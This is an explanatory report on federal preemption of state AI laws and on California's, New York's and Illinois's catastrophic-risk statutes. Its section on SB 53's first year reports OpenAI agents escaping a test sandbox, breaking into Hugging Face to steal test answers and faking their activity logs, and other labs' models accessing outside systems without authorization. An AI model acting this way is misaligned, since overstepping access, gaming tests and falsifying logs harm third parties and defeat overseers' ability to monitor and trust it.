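# Federal Preemption of State AI Laws and the Regulation of Catastrophic Risk

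## What does it mean for federal law to preempt state AI rules?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In the United States, both the federal government and the states can regulate companies that build artificial intelligence, and federal law prevails where the two conflict. Since 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have tried to replace state AI laws with a single national rule or to block them outright. A few of these state laws deal with disasters, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

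The dispute arose because state legislatures passed AI laws while Congress passed no general one. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) attributes Congress's delay to the breadth of AI's effects and the speed at which the technology changes. CCIA, a technology trade group that favors preemption, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Very few of them concern catastrophe, and California's SB 53 was the first that did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have closely related measures.

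Companies that operate nationally do not want to follow fifty different sets of rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wrote that a single national rule would in principle lower compliance costs for small firms, reduce legal uncertainty for businesses that adopt AI, and avoid putting companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. State lawmakers see preemption as an attack on work they have already done. Their national association told S&P Global (2025) that it opposes any override of state AI laws, whether by the president or by Congress. The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that this will not end the patchwork of state laws.

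### Three ways federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Courts have built preemption doctrine on that clause. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts the cases into express, field and conflict preemption. In all three, courts try to determine what Congress intended, relying mainly on the statute's text.

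In express preemption, the plainest kind, Congress writes a clause that names the state laws it displaces. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in a few listed areas, including incident reporting (the duty to tell a government about dangerous events). Small differences in a clause's wording can change which state laws survive. The federal meat inspection law bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, and the Supreme Court relied on that phrase to strike down California's slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules. The Court has read the same phrase in other statutes to allow state requirements that match the federal ones. The White House's AI proposal would displace state laws that impose "undue burdens". Judges would have little guidance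 in applying that phrase, which, as Just Security points out, has no established meaning in preemption law.

In field preemption, a court infers without an express clause that Congress meant to take over a whole subject, either because federal regulation of it is so pervasive or because the federal interest in it is so dominant. If Congress created an agency to license every stage of building an advanced AI model, a court might conclude that it had left the states no room. Judges are wary of finding field preemption because it displaces even state rules that are compatible with the federal ones. Adkins and colleagues note that a detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that a Senate bill could let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation by having the Commerce Department's testing center,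 CAISI, help them develop voluntary best practices. Given judges' wariness, that seems unlikely, since voluntary practices are weak evidence that Congress wanted to exclude the states.

Conflict preemption applies when a state law is incompatible with federal law. Suppose a state ordered AI companies to publish the details of a stolen model within a day, while a federal rule required them to keep those details secret for a month. Companies could not obey both, so the state order would be preempted. A state law can also be preempted when companies could obey both, if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, a state law that demanded more than a deliberately chosen federal maximum would be this kind of obstacle.

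The three kinds of preemption overlap, so a federal statute can preempt a state law that it appears to protect. Many federal statutes contain a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the statute leaves alone. The savings clause in the federal car safety law preserves liability under common law, the law that judges develop case by case. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause to find that the statute did not expressly preempt a lawsuit against a carmaker, but it held that the statute preempted the lawsuit by implication. The Court also presumes, though inconsistently, that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless it clearly means to. Several appeals courts no longer apply this presumption when a statute has an express preemption clause.

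Preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation that rests on one. Up to late 2026, the main attempts to override state AI laws had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of them is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) observes.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

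State laws and federal bills on AI disasters share a few terms, often defined in nearly the same words as in California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training that modifies the model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.

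The threshold depends on computing power rather than on what a model can do, which makes it fairly easy to tell who is covered, though with some loss of accuracy. California's legislature acknowledged this in the law's opening findings, warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks later and may need further legislation.

Catastrophic risk has a numerical definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three routes:

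- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The harm must also come from one incident, so two thousand unconnected frauds of $1 million each would not qualify, even though they would cost $2 billion in total.

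The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars and the same three routes. On the first route, it adds cyber weapons to the list and replaces the test of whether the model's help was expert-level with whether it was publicly unavailable. Adding cyber weapons could matter because the federal text then covers help with a cyber weapon whether or not a human is supervising the model. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a cyberattack seems to fall outside California's definition, since a human is supervising. The New York State Senate's text opens its definition with the same words as California's. So Washington and the states mostly agree on what a catastrophe would be, but they disagree about who should guard against it and what developers should have to do.

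### One rule under a floor, a ceiling and a moratorium

Suppose a state requires frontier developers to tell its emergency office within 24 hours of discovering that their model weights have been stolen. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model.) California has a real 24-hour duty, but it applies only when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the ordinary deadline there is 15 days. Now suppose Congress passes a law requiring developers to report such thefts to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

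Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum. It displaces weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force, so the state's 24-hour rule survives. The developer must report to the state within 24 hours and to the Commerce Department within three days. The federal rule would displace a neighboring state's ten-day deadline. Some consumer finance statutes already work this way. Under them, a state law that protects consumers better than the federal statute does not count as inconsistent with it. The hard part is deciding which rule is stricter. A state might require a report within 24 hours but only for thefts that lead to injury, while the federal rule allows three days but covers every theft. In a few of the consumer statutes, Congress gave a federal agency the job of deciding.

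Ceiling preemption makes the federal rule a maximum as well. The state's 24-hour rule is void, and the developer has three days to report. The state finds out when the Commerce Department chooses to tell it, unless Congress has provided for the state to get a copy of the report. Depending on the preemption clause, the state might still be able to keep a 72-hour rule. The car safety statute, for example, allows state standards that are identical to the federal ones.

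A moratorium is a ban on state AI laws for a set period, and Congress can impose one without writing any rule to fill the gap. The 24-hour reporting duty would then lapse, and no AI-specific law would require a developer that lost its weights to tell any government. Congress considered a moratorium of this type in 2025. The version first introduced in the House applied nationwide, with a narrow exemption for criminal laws, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Its supporters later cut the moratorium from ten years to five, exempted generally applicable laws and tied it to federal broadband money. Even so, LawAI, a legal research institute, judged that it would have removed nearly all AI-specific state regulation and "replaced it with nothing".

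Congress can also pair temporary preemption with federal duties. A House draft of June 2026, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have imposed federal requirements on frontier developers and restricted state laws on model development for three years. The state could not enforce the hypothetical 24-hour rule during those three years, but it could afterwards unless Congress renewed the ban.

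### Who regulates, and how much

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) asks whether the states, the federal government or both should govern AI. How strict the rules should be is a separate question. The White House's slogan, a "minimally burdensome national standard," combines the two, with "national" referring to who regulates and "minimally burdensome" to how strictly. Neither implies the other, because a national standard can be stricter than a state's. If Congress had set a 12-hour deadline in the example above, a federal ceiling would have produced faster reporting than the state required, while still taking away the state's power to require more.

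American law includes both strict and lenient rules at both the federal and state levels. Private companies have been able to own and run nuclear plants since 1954, but only under a demanding federal license, and the Supreme Court has held that the federal government, not the states, regulates the plants' safety. Exclusive federal control can also be lenient. In a 1947 case, the Court threw out state claims against a grain warehouse even where the federal standards were weaker than the state's. Among the states, Virginia bans uranium mining altogether, and the Court let the ban stand in 2019 because the federal nuclear regulator has no authority over mining on private land. Colorado chose lighter rules in May 2026, when it replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one based on notices. It was facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and from the Justice Department at the time, but no federal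 statute had compelled the change.

The usual arguments about preemption concern who should regulate AI, not how strictly. Adkins and colleagues list uniform rules and concentrated federal expertise in favor of preemption. Against it, they list local experimentation, closer democratic accountability and the role of state courts in compensating people whom regulators failed to protect. None of these is a reason for strict or lenient rules. Economic claims are harder to classify, because they may depend on both who regulates and how strictly. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Adoption might speed up because companies face a single set of rules or because those rules are lax,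 and a demanding national standard would provide only the first benefit. Similarly, wanting strict rules on catastrophic risk is not in itself a reason to prefer that states write them, unless one also expects Congress to write weak ones.

### Timeline

Broadband Breakfast gives dates for most of the federal moves, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the Illinois bill shortly before the House draft of June 2026.

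- May 2025: Congress debates a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws.
- March 20, 2026: The White House publishes its legislative framework for AI.
- May 2026: Illinois legislators pass SB 315.
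- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release a draft of the Great American AI Act.
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan publishes a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act with floor preemption.
- December 2026: Democrats prepare to take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

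## What do state laws require on catastrophic risk?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they publish, and report certain accidents to the state. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in during 2027 and 2028. New York and Illinois took most of their wording, including whole paragraphs, from California's statute.

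When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal with the legislature to change it. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act into line with California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

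### The duties that all three laws share

The laws divide frontier developers into two tiers by revenue. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

The main duty concerns the safety framework, which SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the text, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about such a model, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models that it runs only internally. The state does not prescribe how a company handles these topics. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it could probably meet that requirement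 by admitting that it seldom uses them.

The law gets most of its force from requiring companies to "comply with" the commitments they publish, which lets the state fine a company that breaks one. But a company can change a commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen its framework, release a model under the looser terms, and tell the public about the change a few weeks later.

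When releasing a new model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. Without these confidential summaries, the state would know little about unreleased models, because transparency reports are required only at release.

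Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". All three laws list the same four kinds:

- Someone gets into, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

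Under the three laws, deception is the only kind of incident that companies may have to report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government copied a company's best model but harmed nobody with it, none of the laws would require a report. When SB 53 passed, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that New York's original bill was broader on this point, but New York has since adopted California's wording.

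### How the laws differ

The table compares SB 53 with New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
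| Catastrophe threshold | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
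| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff | None in the act | Safety staff |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for company filings | Attorney general; emergency management agency for company filings |
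| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Company filings January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |

The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that could have to pay it, although a state could count several violations separately. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but they face no fine under these provisions because the penalty clause in each act applies only to large developers. A well-funded startup with little revenue could train a frontier model, hide a fatal accident and owe no fine under any of the three acts.

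New York's act gives its regulator more authority than California's or Illinois's. The Department of Financial Services can write rules to carry out the act and can consider requiring further reports or publications. California allows regulations only on a narrow point about federal equivalents, and the Illinois act contains no general rulemaking power. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and charge them for the cost of running the program.

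California and Illinois protect employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. The amendments also dropped contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees who report a violation of law.

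California gives the whistleblowers it covers stronger protection than Illinois does. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also award attorney's fees and order a temporary halt to the retaliation. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation without these remedies and added that its act creates no private right to sue, so an employee there would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

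### Accepting federal rules in place of state ones

Each law lets a developer comply by following a federal rule under certain conditions. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal version meets the state's reporting duty by doing so, but also violates state law if it fails to. The federal version does not have to require that reports go to California, so by designating it, the state could stop receiving incident reports itself.

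New York's clause is nearly identical, but it requires a developer that chooses the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal government. In both states, the arrangement covers only incident reporting, and developers must still publish and follow a framework.

The Illinois clause goes furthest because it lets compliance with a federal rule satisfy the whole act, but its conditions are also harder to meet. The federal rule must match Illinois on incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least about as strict as the state's. Neither voluntary federal testing nor a federal law that required only disclosure would qualify.

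These clauses weaken the argument that companies need preemption to avoid duplicate paperwork. A developer could file one incident report under one federal standard and satisfy all three states, with a copy to New York. Preemption would let Congress decide whether the federal rule is good enough, while these clauses leave that decision to the states, which can withdraw their acceptance if the rule weakens. But the clauses do little about duplication elsewhere, and they depend on three agencies reaching the same judgment. SB 53 also has a separate clause saying that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true even without that clause.

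### How the laws narrowed to disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and it would have imposed duties before training began, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers would have had to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a way to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Eight members of California's congressional delegation wrote to Governor Newsom that the dangers were "hypothetical". He vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

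State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, later introduced SB 53. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 still required yearly audits, starting in 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow first. The final amendments removed the audits, limited most reportable incidents to those that had caused actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's later analysis. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which has the same limit.

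The remaining requirements are duties to disclose. None of the three laws requires a license to train or release a model. New York and Illinois do bar a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current company filing, but the filing covers ownership and contacts, and neither act lets the agency reject it because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

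None of the three laws gives an official the power to delay, block or recall a model. California's act provides for court orders only to protect whistleblowers. The laws don't set a maximum level of risk, prescribe a test that a model must pass, or require a shutdown mechanism. They create no new liability to victims, but they leave existing remedies in place, so an injured person could still sue under ordinary state law. A developer could apparently find that its new model carried a serious risk of catastrophe, publish an accurate summary of that finding and release the model anyway, as long as its own framework allowed this.

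California deliberately made SB 53 a disclosure law. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to build up information for later policy instead of restricting what models can do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but that waiting leaves people exposed, so the state should first make companies produce evidence and then check it. This is a reasonable defense of a disclosure law, but it depends on the disclosures being informative and on someone checking them. The first year in California gives reason to doubt both.

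### The first year of SB 53

Musk's company xAI has published a safety framework, as SB 53 requires. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the framework bare-bones, says it describes the company's practices only in cursory and general terms, and sees no realistic way for California to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors provide. Bullock approves of the law's light touch. The problem is the drafting, which lets a company address each of the ten required topics without disclosing much.

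New York's act may lead to more detailed frameworks from 2027. It requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and the Department of Financial Services could write rules defining what counts as detail. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies very closely.

Incident reporting had its first serious test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had exploited a software flaw during an internal test, reached the internet without permission and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local's account of an investigation by the research nonprofit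 METR. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The episode clearly falls outside three of the four kinds of incident, since no one died or was injured and the damage came nowhere near a billion dollars. The deception category is less clear. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like getting around a developer's monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the statute as excluding the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. OpenAI would also have had to report the episode only if it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase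 that leaves a company plenty of room to decide that it did not.

New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but they define an incident in the same words, so on Snow's reading OpenAI would not have had to report the attack there either. The 24-hour rule is also limited as an early warning, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have occurred.

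Outsiders learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it and OpenAI gave investigators access. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, limiting the research groups METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards or its response had been adequate. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents in which their models accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and SB 53 did not cover those either, Mission Local reports.

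There is little evidence on compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start producing yearly anonymized summaries until 2027, so the public cannot tell whether companies have filed many reports or none. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

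After the attack became public, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, and in late September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office says it is also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law. Such an investigation can compel answers that METR had agreed not to seek, but this one began with a disclosure that SB 53, as the state reads it, did not require.

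Few people now defend the law as sufficient. Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the attack, which is plausible, but he wrote the bill. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for a stronger SB 53. Singer and colleagues conclude that California must build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). California lawmakers also want to place independent safety auditors inside frontier companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

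### Who audits the auditors in Illinois?

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside check of developers' claims. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency requirements, and on the strength of its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

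An auditor under this law would have noticed if OpenAI had broken its own framework during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but would not necessarily have objected if the framework was too weak. The act requires the auditor to judge compliance, not whether the company's precautions are adequate to prevent a catastrophe. The state sees less than the auditor does, since the attorney general and the emergency management agency are entitled only to the redacted report.

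Bullock's main worry is that auditors will compete to cause their customers as little trouble as possible, because the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The statute forbids the company and its auditor to hold a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules stop a company from buying a particular finding, but it can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards" and "demonstrated competence" but does not define them for frontier models, and the act gives no agency explicit authority to fill in the details or license auditors. Bullock expects the system to weaken until fear of a later lawsuit is almost all that discourages auditors from rubber-stamping.

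That forecast may be too pessimistic. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the published version must describe the methods and any conflicts of interest, so a careless audit could embarrass the auditing firm. But Bullock blames the law's drafting less than Illinois's limited capacity to run a technical program for out-of-state companies, which a better statute would not fix.

### What would be lost without these laws

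None of the three laws gives a state the power to stop a dangerous model, so no state would lose that power if all three disappeared and nothing replaced them. Most companies would probably keep publishing safety frameworks for a while, since the major developers did so voluntarily before SB 53, according to the law's own findings. But they could drop a commitment without explaining why, or break it without risking a fine. This is a realistic worry, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger points, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited by KQED.

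The confidential summaries on internal use would be a larger loss, because companies have less reason to volunteer them than to publish a framework, and because the summaries concern models that outsiders cannot test. Safety staff in California would lose protection when they warn the authorities about something dangerous but legal. The state's general whistleblower law covers only reports of illegal conduct, and Bullock points out that legal AI development could create serious risks. Illinois's audit requirement would end before the first audit took place.

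The current definition of an incident leaves out a lot, which limits how much would be lost if the incident reports ended. The states could fix that definition, and California's law already requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover. If Congress barred the states from regulating the subject, they could no longer make such changes, and another attack like the Hugging Face one would again become public only if the companies involved chose to disclose it.

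## What do the national frameworks say they are for?

Between May 2025 and March 2026, the White House and its allies in Congress gave mostly economic and strategic reasons for barring states from regulating AI. They described preemption as a way to beat China, protect investment and spare companies from fifty sets of rules. None of their published texts adopts SB 53's idea of a catastrophe or discusses a model escaping its developer's control, though some mention AI-assisted weapons or national security.

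A national AI policy can leave out severe risks, assign them to existing agencies, or give companies legal duties concerning them, as California's SB 53 does. Assigning a risk to an agency can achieve a lot if the agency has money, staff and legal power, but it does not by itself require companies to do anything.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The moratorium had no purpose clause. That section of the bill stated a purpose only for a $500 million appropriation to the Commerce Department, which was to use the money to "modernize and secure" federal computer systems with commercial AI.

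Senate rules explain this odd pairing. A budget bill can pass the Senate without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, but the Byrd rule bars provisions whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to another aim. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, suggested that the committee was preparing to argue that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for the government to buy good AI systems. So the stated purpose is poor evidence of why anyone wanted the moratorium.

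Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, later gave a different reason. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he calls the moratorium "a messaging amendment" that he never expected to leave committee. He says the message was that the federal government should "go first" and decide which parts of AI regulation belong to the states. That is hard to reconcile with a ten-year ban that contained no federal rules. By February 2026, Obernolte was saying he hoped to avoid a moratorium and pass preemption and federal rules in the same bill.

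The committee's text exempted state laws that mainly helped companies deploy AI, as well as general laws that treated AI like any other technology used for the same purpose. Zweifel-Keegan concluded that technology-neutral laws on civil rights, consumer protection and privacy might survive, while rules on developing foundation models (large general-purpose models) would not. A later House version, which appears in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), added an exception for provisions that carry criminal penalties. California's SB 53, signed that September, applies only to AI and relies on civil penalties, so neither the exception for general laws nor the one for criminal penalties would have covered it, and California could not have enforced it until 2035.

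The later House version also joined its conditions for general laws with the word "and". Read literally, it would have spared a consumer protection law only if the law's main purpose was to help AI spread, and almost no such law has that purpose. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and took over the proposal in June, tried to settle the point for his version. According to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, that version would not affect a state's "tech-neutral laws".

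To satisfy the Byrd rule, Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money and renamed it a "temporary pause". A state that accepted part of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing its AI restrictions for ten years. Cruz called this voluntary because a state could turn the money down. His one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, argues for the pause on the grounds that the United States must beat China and that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country. It concedes that AI "will undoubtedly bring challenges" but names none.

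Critics thought the condition covered much more money. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios (2025) that the text would let the administration rescind grants from BEAD, a $42 billion broadband program, and restore them only to states that agreed to the pause. If Calidas was right, the money at stake was 84 times what Cruz's summary suggested, and few states could have afforded to refuse the pause.

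The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws on children's online safety and privacy. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, but the compromise collapsed during a 27-hour voting session. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

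The 99-1 tally exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once the deal had failed. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who sponsored the removal with Blackburn, said it would let Congress work on a new federal framework. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* gives her examples of state laws worth protecting, which concerned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Neither she nor Cruz was arguing about catastrophes, and no state law about them was in force yet.

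### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Three weeks after the vote, the White House published its national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's stated objective is "global AI dominance". It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It names obstacles including red tape, ideological bias in models, and the theft or misuse of American technology.

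The plan was milder on state laws than the moratorium. Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. The White House also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The trade publication CFO Dive noted that the White House did not explain how it would tell a prudent law from a burdensome one.

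The plan covers severe risk in more detail than any of the other texts. The full list of measures, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains a warning that the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House assigned CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to evaluate frontier models for these dangers "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The plan did not require developers to take part.

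The White House also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood". It proposed a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. This research could help prevent a loss of control, but the reason the White House gave was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

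The plan did propose one binding duty related to catastrophe. Institutions with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen both the genetic sequences and the customers. The White House wanted this enforced instead of "relying on voluntary attestation". The duty was meant to help prevent a biological disaster, but it would apply to laboratories and not to AI developers.

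### The defense bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) quotes President Trump arguing for preemption on Truth Social. Trump credited AI investment with helping to make the economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, and warned that state overregulation threatened that growth. He also accused some states of trying to put "DEI ideology" into models, and said that a single federal standard could still protect children.

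Trump's post is the best available guide to the provision's purpose, because its supporters never published a text. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that even the provision's likely wording was unclear. On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit". Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes this as a defeat for a coalition of technology companies backed by the White House's AI chief.

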